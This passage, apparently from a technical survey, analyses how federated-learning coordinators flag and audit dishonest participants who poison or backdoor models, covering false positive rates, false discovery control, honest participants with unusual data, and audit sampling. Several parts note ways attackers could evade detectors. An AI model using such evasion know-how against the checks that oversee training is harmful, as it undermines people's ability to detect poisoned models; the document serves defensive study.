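The false positive rate is 5.1% (50 of 980 honest participants), but precision is only 24% (16 of 66 flagged participants), so about three in four flagged participants are honest. Honest participants with unusual data are also 20 times as likely to be flagged as those with ordinary data, a difference the overall false positive rate does not show.

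Precision depends on the base rate $\pi$, the detection rate $r$ and the false positive rate $f$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

With the same $r$ and $f$, precision would be 80% if a fifth of participants were dishonest, as in many experiments, but only 3% if two in 1,000 were. For half of the flags to be correct in the invented population, the coordinator would have to cut its false positive rate from 5.1% to 1.6% without missing more attackers.

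At the rates Janardhan and colleagues measured, scoring this population would produce 20 correct flags and about 95 false ones, a precision of 17%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a false flag does compared with a missed attacker. A coordinator could also use those harms to set the cut-off.

### Repeated exposure

A small false positive rate adds up over many rounds. If the probability of wrongly flagging an honest participant is $p$ in each round, and rounds are independent, the probability of doing so at least once in $T$ rounds is

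$$1 - (1-p)^T$$

If scores are normal, a one-sided three-sigma rule flags 0.135% of honest participants per round. Over 100 rounds, it flags about 12.6% of them at least once, or 124 of the 980 honest participants in the invented population. With a false positive rate of 5.1% per round, the share flagged at least once would be 41% after ten rounds and 99.5% after 100.

To keep the probability of a false flag at 1% over 100 rounds, the coordinator would need a cut-off of about 3.7 standard deviations instead of 3. But this relies on the normal distribution far out in its tail, where it is usually least reliable. Only the rounds a participant joins count towards $T$, so a phone that the coordinator selects once every 100 rounds has far fewer chances of a false flag than a hospital that joins every round.

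Rounds are probably not independent, because participants keep much of the same data. *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* reports that ordinary participants' scores tended to settle as training went on, while the participant with altered data stayed far from the rest. Janardhan and colleagues' results also suggest dependence. Their framework quarantined four of the 50 honest participants for repeated anomalies in the final round. If false flags, which occurred at a rate of 9.68%, had been independent between rounds, the probability of two in a row would have been 0.94%, and the expected number of quarantined honest participants would have been about 0.5.

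Dependence between rounds reduces the number of honest participants who ever receive a false flag, but the total number of false flags stays the same. If the coordinator flagged the same 50 honest participants, or 5%, in every round, the other 95% would never be flagged, but requiring two flags in a row would not protect any of the 50.

### Controlling the share of false flags

Capping the false positive rate limits how often the coordinator flags honest participants, but it doesn't determine what share of the flags are wrong. The false discovery rate is the expected value of that share, which is counted as zero when there are no flags.

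The standard way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The coordinator gives each participant a p-value, the probability that an honest participant would score at least as high. It sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest and flags the first $k$ participants, where $k$ is the largest number for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,\alpha}{N}$$

and $\alpha$ is the target rate. With 1,000 participants and a target of 10%, flagging 20 requires the 20th smallest p-value to be at most 0.002. The p-values therefore have to be accurate for very high scores. If the coordinator assumed normality and used the cut-off from Janardhan and colleagues' calibration, it would assign a p-value of 0.0016 to a score that about 5% of honest updates exceeded.

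Qian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ByMI*, avoid p-values. Each participant randomly splits its data into two halves and sends a gradient for each, $g_{1k}$ and $g_{2k}$. The coordinator calculates a robust centre $\hat g$ from the gradients for the first halves and scores each participant by

$$W_k = (g_{1k} - \hat g)^\top\, \Omega\, (g_{2k} - \hat g)$$

where the matrix $\Omega$ puts the parameters on a common scale. If an honest participant deviates from the centre only by chance, its two deviations are unrelated, and their product is as likely to be negative as positive. A dishonest participant deviates in the same direction on both halves and gets a large positive score. With one parameter and a centre of 0, honest gradients of 0.3 and −0.2 give a score of −0.06, while dishonest gradients of 2.0 and 1.8 give 3.6.

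Large negative scores therefore indicate how many honest participants have large positive scores by chance. The coordinator uses the smallest threshold $L$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{k : W_k \le -L\}}{\#\{k : W_k \ge L\}} \le \alpha$$

Suppose 20 participants score 2 or more and one scores −2 or less. The estimated share of false flags is (1 + 1)/20 = 10%, so a threshold of 2 meets a 10% target. Because the numerator is at least 1, the coordinator can meet this target only by flagging at least ten participants or none. The method would therefore work poorly for a group with two or three attackers.

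Qian and colleagues tested ByMI on three image data sets, using 124 or 149 participants, a tenth of them dishonest. The target false discovery rate, the average share of flags that are false, was 10%. ByMI's rate was 5.4% to 10.4%, and it caught 76% to 100% of dishonest participants. A Benjamini–Hochberg method with approximate p-values had a rate of 54% to 89%. Three methods that flagged a fixed number of participants, including Krum, had rates of 25% to 96%. The researchers set that number at 1.2 times the true number of dishonest participants, so even a perfect ranking would have produced some false flags.

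These results depend on all honest data coming from the same distribution. An honest participant with unusual data deviates in the same direction on both halves, just like an attacker. If all 80 unusual but honest participants and all 20 dishonest ones in the invented population had large positive scores, and nobody had a large negative score, ByMI would estimate that 1% of the 100 flags were false, when the true share would be 80%.

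ByMI also assumes that attackers deviate on both halves. The coordinator cannot see how a participant split its data, so a dishonest participant could send an ordinary gradient for one half and a harmful one for the other. Its score could then be close to zero or negative, even though the average of its two gradients was harmful. The experiments did not include such an attack. ByMI removes flagged participants without testing them directly, but a coordinator could instead use the flags to choose whom to test.

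*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to networks without a coordinator. Each participant scores its neighbours, sets its own threshold and stops accepting models from those it flags, again without a direct test. The paper leaves out the 1 in the numerator, which lets a participant flag just one or two neighbours but makes the estimate less cautious. If only one neighbour has a large positive score and none has a large negative one, the estimated share of false flags is zero.

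Zhang and colleagues also assume that honest participants' data come from the same distribution, and their guarantees are for large networks. When a participant has few dishonest neighbours, the number of false flags is at most $2(\ln m)^3$ with high probability, where $m$ is the number of participants. For the 150 participants in their experiments, this limit is 252, which is more than the number of participants. Their guarantee on the share of false flags would require a participant to have about 252 dishonest neighbours.

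The average share of false flags ranged from 3.6% to 39.9% in tests on handwritten digits and clothing images, where a fifth of participants were dishonest and the target was 20%. It exceeded the target in five of 18 settings, although the paper describes the results as below 20%. The average over all 18 was 17.4%, and each setting had only five runs, so some of the excess may be due to chance. Participants caught nearly all their dishonest neighbours in every setting.

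A false discovery rate target of 10% or 20% makes sense when flagged participants are excluded, but it is too strict when the coordinator tests them. In the invented population, a coordinator with a 10% target would flag only about 22 participants, even if it found all 20 dishonest ones, leaving 28 of its 50 tests unused. It could accept a rate of 60% and still have enough tests for everyone it flagged.

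## Why honest participants with unusual data score as risky

Most of the scores so far measure the distance between a participant's update and the others. An honest participant with rare data sends a distant update because its data support a different model.

### A two-class example

Suppose ten clinics train a model that estimates only one number, the probability $p$ that a patient has a certain rare disease. In nine ordinary clinics, 10% of patients have the disease. The tenth is a specialist clinic where every patient has it. If the model stores $p$ as log-odds and trains with the usual two-class loss, one step of length 1 gives clinic $k$ the update

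$$\Delta_k = q_k - p$$

where $q_k$ is the share of its patients who have the disease. Training starts at $p = 0.5$. With equal weights, it settles where the ten honest updates average zero, at $p = (9 \times 0.1 + 1)/10 = 0.19$.

| Clinic | Update at $p = 0.5$ | Update at $p = 0.19$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, honest | −0.40 | −0.09 |
| Specialist, honest | +0.50 | +0.81 |
| Ordinary, labels every patient as ill | +0.50 | +0.81 |
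| Ordinary, reverses its update | +0.40 | +0.09 |

The specialist clinic's update points the opposite way from the ordinary ones throughout training and stands out more over time. When the model reaches the right answer for all ten clinics together, the specialist's update is nine times as long as an ordinary one. If the coordinator excluded the specialist, $p$ would settle at 0.10 instead.

A dishonest clinic that labels every patient as ill sends exactly the same update as the honest specialist. A dishonest clinic that reverses its update sends a shorter update than the specialist and gets a lower risk score.

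### Two populations that send the same updates

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, who proved that history can help against random variation, also proved that some ambiguity remains when participants' data differ. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020), they consider a participant whose update looks "weird". They argue that the coordinator cannot tell whether the participant is malicious, in which case the update should be ignored, or holds unrepresentative data, in which case the update is a valuable source of specialised knowledge.

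Their proof compares two populations. As a numerical example, suppose 100 participants train a model with one parameter, $x$. For 96 of them, the loss is $x^2/2$, which is lowest at $x = 0$. The other four send updates that fit a loss of $x^2/2 - 5x$, which is lowest at $x = 5$.

- In the first population, all 100 are honest. The average loss is lowest at $x = 0.2$.
- In the second, the four are dishonest and only act as if they had that loss. The right answer for the 96 honest participants is $x = 0$.

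The coordinator receives the same messages in both cases, so any method gives the same result for both. That result is at least 0.1 away from one of the two right answers. More training rounds do not help, because even a coordinator that knew all 100 loss functions exactly would not know whether to count the last four.

In general, let $\delta$ be the share of dishonest participants, and let $\zeta^2$ limit the average squared distance between honest participants' gradients and their mean. For any method, there are problems on which its loss exceeds the best possible loss by at least

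$$\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{8\mu}$$

where $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves. In the example, $\delta = 0.04$ and $\zeta = \mu = 1$, so the excess is at least 0.005. The constant in the published proof is twice as large because a factor of ½ is missing, but this doesn't change how the error depends on $\delta$ and $\zeta$.

The attack in this proof is fairly mild because the four have to behave like plausible honest participants to stay indistinguishable, which limits how far they can move the model. But the bound is on the average loss, and a backdoor can do serious harm while barely changing it. Karimireddy and colleagues leave backdoors out of their analysis.

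They also say that if a model is large enough to fit every honest participant's data at once, all honest gradients shrink towards zero as training succeeds, and harmful updates become easier to notice. In the clinic example, a model that also received patients' test results could learn to diagnose both the specialist's and the ordinary clinics' patients correctly. The specialist's updates would then look ordinary late in training.

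This may come too late for the specialist. Its updates would still stand out early on, and if the coordinator excluded it then, the model might never learn to fit its data. The proof also requires disagreement among honest participants to shrink quickly enough. With 2% of participants dishonest, the average squared distance between honest gradients and their mean would have to stay below $0.83/c$ times the mean gradient's squared length, where $c$ depends on the method for combining updates.

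### The breakdown point

A fixed limit such as $\zeta^2$ is often unrealistic, because honest gradients can differ more and more as the model moves away from its best value. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that this happens even in ordinary least-squares regression. They use two numbers, $G$ and $B$, instead:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\|\nabla L_i - \nabla L_H\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\|\nabla L_H\|^2$$

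Here $H$ is the set of honest participants, $L_i$ is participant $i$'s loss and $L_H$ is their average loss. $G^2$ bounds the disagreement that remains at the best model, where the average gradient is zero. $B^2$ limits how fast disagreement grows with the squared length of the average gradient.

In one of their examples, two honest participants have gradients of $\theta$ and 0. The mean is $\theta/2$, and each gradient is $\theta/2$ away from it. The average squared distance therefore equals the squared length of the mean, so $G = 0$ and $B^2 = 1$.

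If $f$ of the $n$ participants are dishonest, no method can guarantee a limited error for all such problems unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, write the condition with ≤, but in the original proof the error can already be arbitrarily large when the two sides are equal. Below this breakdown point, the smallest error that a method can guarantee is at least

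$$\frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}$$

The last two columns of the table give the second fraction.

| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | Fraction with 2% dishonest | Fraction with 9% dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.021 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.022 | 0.141 |
| 8 | 10% | 0.025 | 0.900 |

An honest majority is enough to bound the error only when $B = 0$. When $B^2 = 8$, dishonest participants can make the error arbitrarily large if they are a tenth of the total, and the minimum error rises steeply as their share approaches a tenth. In the invented population of 1,000, where 2% are dishonest, the error can be bounded until $B^2$ reaches 48.

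The proof again depends on not knowing who is honest. One group of $f$ participants favours one model, and a second group of the same size favours a distant one. The remaining participants have such a flat loss that they barely prefer one model over the other. Either group could be the dishonest one. A larger $B$ allows the remaining participants' loss to be flatter and the two models to be farther apart.

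These are worst cases, and training can go better in practice. Allouah and colleagues trained a regression model with seven honest participants, each holding a single, different data point, and three dishonest ones. A robust method still succeeded against four standard attacks.

### What this means for ranking and testing

The theorems limit the accuracy of the trained model and don't give detection or false positive rates, but the argument behind them also applies to ranking participants. In the example with 100 participants, the same four send the same updates in both populations, so any score computed from updates ranks them equally high in both. Testing those four finds four dishonest participants in one population and four honest ones in the other.

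A ranking can still catch attackers that don't imitate a plausible honest participant. Keeping a history of each participant does not help against those that do. Gaucher and colleagues show that when participants send exact gradients, and few enough are dishonest, a coordinator that ignores who sent what can come within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. The coordinator does need to know who sent what when participants train on small random batches. A history therefore removes random variation, but it doesn't show whether a lasting difference comes from honest data or an attack.

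A direct test resolves the ambiguity only if it adds information that the updates lack. Suppose the coordinator in the clinic example has excluded the specialist, so $p$ is 0.10, and now tests an update from the specialist that would raise $p$ to 0.12. If 10% of patients in the test data are ill, the average loss rises from 0.325 to 0.327, so the specialist fails. If 19% are ill, as in the ten clinics combined, the loss falls from 0.523 to 0.506, and the specialist passes.

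Choosing the test data therefore means deciding whom the model should serve. Even the better test data would not expose the dishonest clinic that labels everyone as ill, because its update is the same as the specialist's. Rerunning the training would not expose it either, because the clinic did train on the labels it holds. A doctor who reviewed some of the records could tell the two clinics apart.

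The coordinator can also add information by setting a standard of acceptable behaviour. If it decides that the model must never classify a green car as a bird, it can test for that regardless of what a participant's data look like. The standard has to be one that no honest participant's data would violate.

Some tests add no outside information, even though they seem to. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes SafeFL, in which the coordinator makes its own test data. The coordinator saves the first 25 or 30 shared models and adjusts 100 artificial examples until training on them reproduces the changes between those models. It then measures the loss of each participant's model on the examples and ignores the models it flags for that round. Because the shared models were built from participants' updates, the artificial examples contain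 no independent evidence about whose data are genuine. They may expose clumsy attacks, but they cannot distinguish a specialist clinic with genuine data from a dishonest participant whose updates look the same.

### Measured false positive rates

Dou and colleagues also ran existing detectors on 100 honest participants, so every flag was false. On CIFAR-10, FLAME flagged 43% of participants, FLDetector 35%, and FLTrust 18%, even though FLTrust has its own reference data. Across five data sets, FLTrust flagged between 11% and 25%.

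The skew in this CIFAR-10 test was moderate. Two random examples from the same participant shared a class about 28% of the time, compared with 10% if all participants had the same mix of classes. The BackFed benchmark found a similar rate for FLAME but a much lower one for FLDetector, so the figures depend heavily on the set-up.

The error rates that Dou and colleagues report under attack are less reliable. In one case, FLDetector has a false positive rate of 100% and misses no attackers. With 30% of participants malicious, it should have classified 30% of all participants correctly, but the paper reports 70%. This row and others are consistent only if the two error columns are swapped. The version of SafeFL that flags every participant whose loss is above the median should flag about half of the honest participants when there are no attackers, but the paper reports that it classified 92%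 to 99% correctly.

In *FedSurrogate*, Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences on 16 honest and four malicious participants, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across four image data sets and three backdoor attacks.

| Defence | False positive rate | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | 1.0–42.1% | 28.7–99.8% |
| FedGrad | 43.1–100% | 1.0–100% |
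| FLAME | 31.4–32.0% | 99.8–100% |
| FLShield | 1.0–9.3% | 6.2–99.0% |
| Snowball | 87.6–87.7% | 99.8–100% |
| AlignIns | 6.2–58.0% | 29.7–100% |
| SPMC | 1.0–7.2% | 1.0% |
| FedSurrogate | 1.1–9.1% | 98.8–100% |

FedSurrogate is the only method that combined a false positive rate below 10% with catching nearly all attackers in every test. Its false positive rate was not always the lowest, although the paper claims it was. Against one attack on CIFAR-100, FoolsGold flagged 1.0% of honest participants and caught 99.8% of attackers, while FedSurrogate flagged 7.9% and caught 98.8%.

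Two of the rates hardly vary, which suggests that they result from a built-in quota. FLAME's rate is almost exactly five of the 16 honest participants, as it would be if FLAME always accepted 11 of the 20 participants and caught all four attackers. Snowball's rate is almost exactly 14 of 16. With a quota, these defences would flag about as many honest participants even if the participants' data were similar.

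Few experiments change only the skew and report false positives at each level. In one that does, by Shrestha and Joshi, the share of honest updates rejected rose from 9.7% with moderately skewed data to 23.1% with strongly skewed data. Abacha and colleagues compare skewed with identically distributed data, but report only accuracy and attack success. Against the AlignIns defense, backdoors on CIFAR-10 succeeded 0.3% of the time on average with identically distributed data and 60.7% with skewed data. Skewed data can therefore hide attackers as well as make honest participants look suspicious.

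### Results that point the other way

In another experiment, Dou and colleagues increased the skew on CIFAR-10 in five steps, from identical distributions to participants whose data was about 90% one class. The share of participants that detectors classified correctly mostly stayed level or rose. Under one attack, FLDetector's share rose from 89% to 100%, although they explain that heterogeneity makes its predictions harder.

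The way the experiment divides the data may explain part of this. The experiment puts participants into ten groups of ten, each specialising in a different class. Even at the highest skew, every participant has about nine others with similar data, so no one is in the position of the specialist clinic. The results also combine mistakes about honest and malicious participants, so a rise in the total could hide an increase in false positives.

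Mahdavi and colleagues found that TinyGuard's "detection precision" was 0.80 at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and 0.81 at both 0.25 and 0.1. They suggest that malicious updates become easier to distinguish when honest ones vary more. This would be surprising, since greater variation normally makes outliers harder to detect.

The test used only sign flipping, which many detectors recognise easily by its direction. TinyGuard does not measure direction, so this probably does not explain the result. A pure sign flip changes only two of TinyGuard's features, so it should be one of the harder attacks for TinyGuard to detect. Detection would be easier if the attackers also rescaled their updates, but the paper does not state whether they did in this test.

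The figure may not measure precision. If it is the share of the 50 participants classified correctly, a detector that flagged nobody would score 0.80, and a rise to 0.81 would mean only half a participant more classified correctly per round. The model's accuracy also fell from 67.8% to 30.6% as the skew increased. The result is therefore weak evidence that heterogeneity is harmless.

### Comparing participants with similar ones

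One long-standing remedy is to compare each participant only with similar ones. The coordinator could group hospitals by specialty, or phones by language, and measure each participant's distance from the centre of its own group. Each group needs a minimum size, because a group of one or two has no meaningful centre.

In the earlier threshold example, a cut-off based on the whole population's median and MAD flagged about 57 of the 80 honest participants with unusual data, whose scores averaged 4. If their scores were normally distributed, a cut-off three standard deviations above their own group's average would flag only 0.1 of the 80 on average.

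But the same change helps dishonest participants that join the group. A participant with a score of 4 stands out among ordinary participants but is average among the unusual ones. If participants choose their own group, an attacker can pick the one where its update looks most normal, and an attacker with several accounts could take over a small group.

Participants may also have to reveal sensitive attributes, such as ethnicity or a medical specialty, to be grouped fairly. The coordinator can avoid this by clustering the updates and treating only isolated ones as suspicious. However, colluding attackers also form clusters, while the only clinic that treats a particular disease remains isolated.

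### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a remedy that protects the model without judging individual participants. The coordinator shuffles the updates, divides them into small buckets of $s$ updates, and averages each bucket. It then applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the averages.

Suppose 51 honest participants send −1 and 50 send +1. The mean is about −0.01, but the median is −1, even though nearly half of the participants sent +1. If the coordinator first averages random pairs, about half of the pairs contain one of each value and average 0. The median of the pair averages is then usually 0, close to the true mean.

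The experiments used handwritten digits. The first had 20 honest participants and no attackers, and some classes were much rarer than others. In the second, five of the 25 participants were dishonest, and all five copied one honest participant's update, an attack called "mimic". The table shows accuracy on skewed data, with and without buckets of two.

| Combining rule | No attackers | No attackers, buckets | Mimic | Mimic, buckets |
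|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median of each parameter | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Without bucketing, models trained with the three robust rules learned only the two or three most common classes, even though nobody was attacking. Bucketing recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the plain average still did best in both tests.

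It can also be hard to assign blame in a mimic attack. The attackers copy an honest participant's update, so length and direction don't distinguish their updates from honest ones. A similarity score such as FoolsGold's would be high for the attackers, but just as high for the honest participant they copied.

Buckets of size $s$ cut the variance of honest averages by a factor of $s$, but a single dishonest member can contaminate a whole bucket. With five dishonest participants out of 25, buckets of two can leave five of 13 averages contaminated, and buckets of three can leave five of nine, a majority. The coordinator can use larger buckets when a smaller share of participants is dishonest. In the invented population, buckets of ten would leave at most 20 of 100 averages contaminated.

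Bucketing does not produce a better ranking, because the coordinator cannot tell from a suspicious average which member of the bucket caused it. Drawing new buckets many times and averaging each participant's bucket scores would still rank participants with unusual data near the top, because they would pull their bucket's average away from the others in every draw.

### Evidence gathered over rounds

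FedSurrogate tries to rescue honest participants that look suspicious only for a while. In each round, it finds the five layers of the model on which participants' updates disagree most, clusters the participants on those layers, and trusts the largest cluster. It then looks again at the remaining suspects, using an alignment score averaged over all the rounds in which it has scored them:

$$s_j^{(r)} = \frac{m_j-1}{m_j}\,s_j^{(r-1)} + \frac{1}{m_j}\,\hat s_j^{(r)}$$

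Here $\hat s_j^{(r)}$ is participant $j$'s score in round $r$, and $m_j$ is the number of rounds scored so far. Without a direct test, the coordinator returns suspects whose average score is at or below a cut-off to the model average with a weight of 0.7. For the others, it replaces the five layers with those of the most similar trusted participant and gives the result a weight of 0.3.

According to the paper's text, honest participants should score high, but its algorithm rescues those that score low. It is therefore unclear from the published formula which participants the method would rescue.

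The cut-off also has a large effect on false positives. On CIFAR-10, raising its upper limit from 0.1 to 0.4 reduced the false positive rate from 24.7% to 3.7%, while the share of attackers caught stayed at 99.8%. Abacha and colleagues chose 0.4 after seeing these results, so the 3.7% may be somewhat optimistic. In their main comparison, the rate on the same data set was 5.2% to 9.1%.

An attacker that poisoned only the layers most important to its backdoor raised the rate to 16.4%. The method also needs a clear honest majority. The backdoor succeeded less than 1.6% of the time when up to 35% of participants were malicious, but 15.3% of the time when 40% were and 74.9% when 45% were.

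Abacha and colleagues argue that averaging separates persistent attackers from honest participants whose anomalies are temporary. This should help a participant that had one unrepresentative batch, but not the specialist clinic, whose patients are unusual in every round. The experiments do not show whether the false flags fell on different participants each time or kept falling on the same one or two.

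## Choosing which participants to test

In the invented population of 1,000, the threshold flagged 66 participants, 16 of whom are dishonest. The coordinator can run only 50 tests a round, so it has to decide which of the 66 to test and whether to test any of the other 934, four of whom are also dishonest. The table shows how many dishonest participants 50 tests would reach in one round on average.

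| Policy | Dishonest participants tested |
|---|---|
| 50 at random from all 1,000 | 1.0 |
| The 50 highest scores | 0 to 16, depending on the order |
| 50 at random from the 66 flagged | 12.1 |
| 40 at random from the flagged, 10 from the unflagged | 9.7 |
| Everyone has a chance, but 20 times higher if flagged | 7.2 |

A coordinator could also choose a set of participants that covers different kinds of risk, but it would need more information than each participant's score.

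### Highest scores first

Testing the participants with the highest scores is the best policy if the ranking is good. But 50 of the 66 participants flagged by the threshold are honest, and in the worst case they score highest and take up all 50 tests. Choosing 50 of the 66 at random doesn't depend on the order of their scores, and on average it tests about 12 of the 16 dishonest participants.

With a fixed order, the coordinator could also keep testing the same honest participants with unusual data while 16 flagged participants never got a test. If it instead moved anyone who passes to the back of the queue for a while, it would get through all 66 in two rounds, with 34 tests left over. The length of this break should probably be random, since a dishonest participant that knew it was exempt for ten rounds could attack during them.

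### Keeping some tests random

Moving ten of the 50 tests to unflagged participants means reaching about 2.4 fewer dishonest participants per round. The ten moved tests reach an average of only 0.04 dishonest participants per round, or about one every 23 rounds, so moving them is a poor way to catch dishonest participants.

Random tests of unflagged participants are still useful because the coordinator cannot estimate how many dishonest participants it failed to flag by testing only flagged ones. The estimate takes many rounds. If 1,000 random tests, spread over 100 rounds, found no dishonest participants, the coordinator could be about 95% confident that fewer than three of the 934 unflagged participants were dishonest. This assumes that the test never misses a dishonest participant and that participants don't change their behavior.

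Random tests also make it riskier for a dishonest participant to stay just below the threshold. If the coordinator tested only flagged participants, such a participant would never face a test. With ten random tests a round, it would have a 66% chance of facing at least one within 100 rounds.

An experiment in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that small random samples can measure damage fairly well. The paper studies participants that train to score well on a published metric in ways that make the model less useful. In one test on clothing images, 9 of the 30 participants left half of the classes out of their training. Accuracy on the published classes rose from 86.8% to 97.2%, while accuracy on the other classes fell from 89.8% to 86.2%. Kim and colleagues call the relative loss, here 4%, the Price of Gaming.

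They then estimated this loss for six patterns of gaming by auditing only some participants. The typical random error was 2.2 percentage points when they audited 10% of participants, 1.1 points at 25% and 0.6 points at 50%. The estimated ranking of the six patterns was closest to the true ranking at 25%, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.77 at both 10% and 50%. With only six patterns, this difference reflects a few swapped places, so it isn't evidence that auditing more participants makes the ranking worse.

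### Sampling more heavily where risk is higher

The coordinator can also give everyone some chance of a test and raise that chance with the risk score. If participant $i$ has weight $w_i$ and there are $B$ tests, its chance is

$$p_i = \frac{B\,w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

as long as no chance exceeds 1. The weights have to differ a lot for this to help. If flagged participants in the invented population have twice the weight of the others, 50 tests reach only 1.7 dishonest participants, hardly more than random testing. A ratio of 20 gives 7.2 and a ratio of 50 gives 9.5, close to the result of splitting the tests 40 to 10.

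Tran-Truong, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *FedMark-FM*, use this kind of sampling in a market where participants sell data and model components for a shared AI system. The market operator measures a participant's value by comparing the system's performance with and without its contribution. It cannot afford to do this for every combination of participants, so it samples them with weights of

$$1 + w_i + r_i + b_i$$

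Here $w_i$ is the uncertainty about the participant's value, $r_i$ is its risk of manipulation, and $b_i$ is meant to reflect how close it is to the cut-off for payment. The 1 means that even a participant with no warning signs can be drawn. A drawn participant gets a direct evaluation if one of the three terms is high enough, and otherwise with a fixed minimum probability.

If each term lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible weight is only four times the smallest, so this sampling would concentrate tests much less than the ratio of 20 above would. The paper also defines $b_i$ as closeness to the cut-off in one place and distance from it in another, so it is unclear which participants the term would favour.

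The operator first draws a group of similar participants and then draws one participant from that group. A group's chance of being drawn does not depend on its size. If the 80 honest participants with unusual data formed one group and everyone else formed another, with equal average weights, each of the 80 would be 11.5 times as likely to be drawn as a member of the larger group. This method suits a market meant to price rare data accurately, but in a search for dishonest participants it would put most of the burden on people with unusual data.

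In simulated markets with 50, 100 and 200 participants, about 12% of whom were trying to cheat, FedMark-FM bought nothing from the cheats. Paying by volume bought 6, 12 and 24 poisoned contributions respectively. But these comparisons are between whole payment rules, so they don't show how much the sampling helped. The risk estimate also lowers a participant's payment directly, whether or not an audit has confirmed the suspicion.

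### Covering different risks

The policies so far treat each test as separate, but one test can make another less useful. If five accounts send nearly identical updates, testing one of them reveals a good deal about the other four. If these accounts also had the five highest scores, a coordinator that followed the ranking would test them all.

Kim and colleagues describe a rule for this situation. Let $f(S)$ be the expected benefit of auditing the set of participants $S$, for example the expected reduction in the Price of Gaming. The coordinator starts with an empty set and keeps adding the participant that increases $f$ the most, until it has used all $B$ tests.

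Suppose three groups of similar accounts carry risks of 8, 5 and 3, and each test of a group's member removes half of the risk remaining in that group. With three tests, the rule works as follows:

| Test | Gain in group 1 | Gain in group 2 | Gain in group 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Group 1 |
| Second | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Group 2 |
| Third | 2 | 1.25 | 1.5 | Group 1 |

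The three tests remove a risk of 8.5. Spending all three on group 1 would remove only 7.

This rule is called greedy because it takes the largest immediate gain and never revises a choice, so it can miss the best set. Suppose the coordinator wants to explain six suspicious incidents with two tests. One participant was involved in incidents 2 to 5, a second in 1 to 3 and a third in 4 to 6. The greedy rule picks the first participant, who was involved in four incidents. Either of the others then adds only one more, for a total of five. Testing the second and third participants would have covered all six.

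A classic theorem, which Kim and colleagues apply to audits, limits how much the greedy rule can lose:

$$f(S_{\text{greedy}}) \ge \left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) f(S_{\text{best}}) \approx 0.63\, f(S_{\text{best}})$$

The proof bounds the gap between the benefit of the participants chosen so far and the benefit of the best set. Adding all $B$ members of the best set would close the gap, so at least one of them must close at least $1/B$ of it, and the greedy choice closes at least as much. After $B$ tests, the remaining gap is at most $(1-1/B)^B$ of the original, which is below $1/e$. With 50 tests, this bound is 36.4%, so the greedy set is worth at least 63.6% of the best one.

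The guarantee requires that an extra test never reduces the benefit, and that returns diminish. In other words, adding participant $i$ to a small set must help at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

$$f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \ \ge\ f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T) \quad \text{for } S \subseteq T,\ i \notin T$$

Diminishing returns are plausible when similar participants reveal similar things, but not always when participants collude. If two participants each plant half of a backdoor, testing either one alone might reveal nothing, even though testing both together exposes the attack. The greedy rule would calculate no gain from adding the first and might never select the second. Kim and colleagues recommend testing pairs and groups of participants to detect collusion, and diminishing returns seem doubtful for these tests.

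The guarantee also applies only to the benefit as the coordinator estimates it. If $f$ adds up individual risk scores, the greedy rule selects the participants with the highest scores, which is the best possible set by that measure. It could still test 50 honest participants if they had the highest scores. Kim and colleagues' experiment on partial audits repeatedly resampled the audited participants and did not compare the greedy rule with other ways of choosing participants.

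### ReplayAudit: when ranking helps and when it hurts

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) directly compares ranked and random testing in a related problem, where a customer pays an untrusted company to fine-tune a language model. An auditor checks individual training steps, rather than participants, by rerunning them. The company must first commit to its records cryptographically, so that it cannot alter them after it learns which steps the auditor will check.

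The auditor ranks the steps using two numbers that the company reports: the change in loss, $d_i$, and the length of the parameter update, $u_i$. It adds up how far each is from its median:

$$a_i = \frac{|d_i - \text{median}(d)|}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}(d)} + \frac{|u_i - \text{median}(u)|}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}(u)}$$

The auditor then picks about 80% of the steps to audit at random from the top 15% of the ranking, and the rest at random from all the steps not yet chosen. The score affects only which steps the auditor checks, and a step fails only if rerunning it gives a different result.

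Xia and colleagues tested this on a 100-step run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They calculated how many audits would give at least a 90% chance of selecting one or more of the steps they had tampered with.

| Tampering | Tampered steps in the top 15 | Audits, random | Audits, ranked | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate multiplied by 4 in 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | −49% |
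| Learning rate multiplied by 4 in 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Update skipped in 5 steps | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | +38% |

Ranking therefore reduced the number of audits by about two thirds for one kind of tampering and increased it by a quarter for the other. It saved proportionally less time than audits, because the auditor has to restart from the last saved checkpoint and may rerun several steps to check one.

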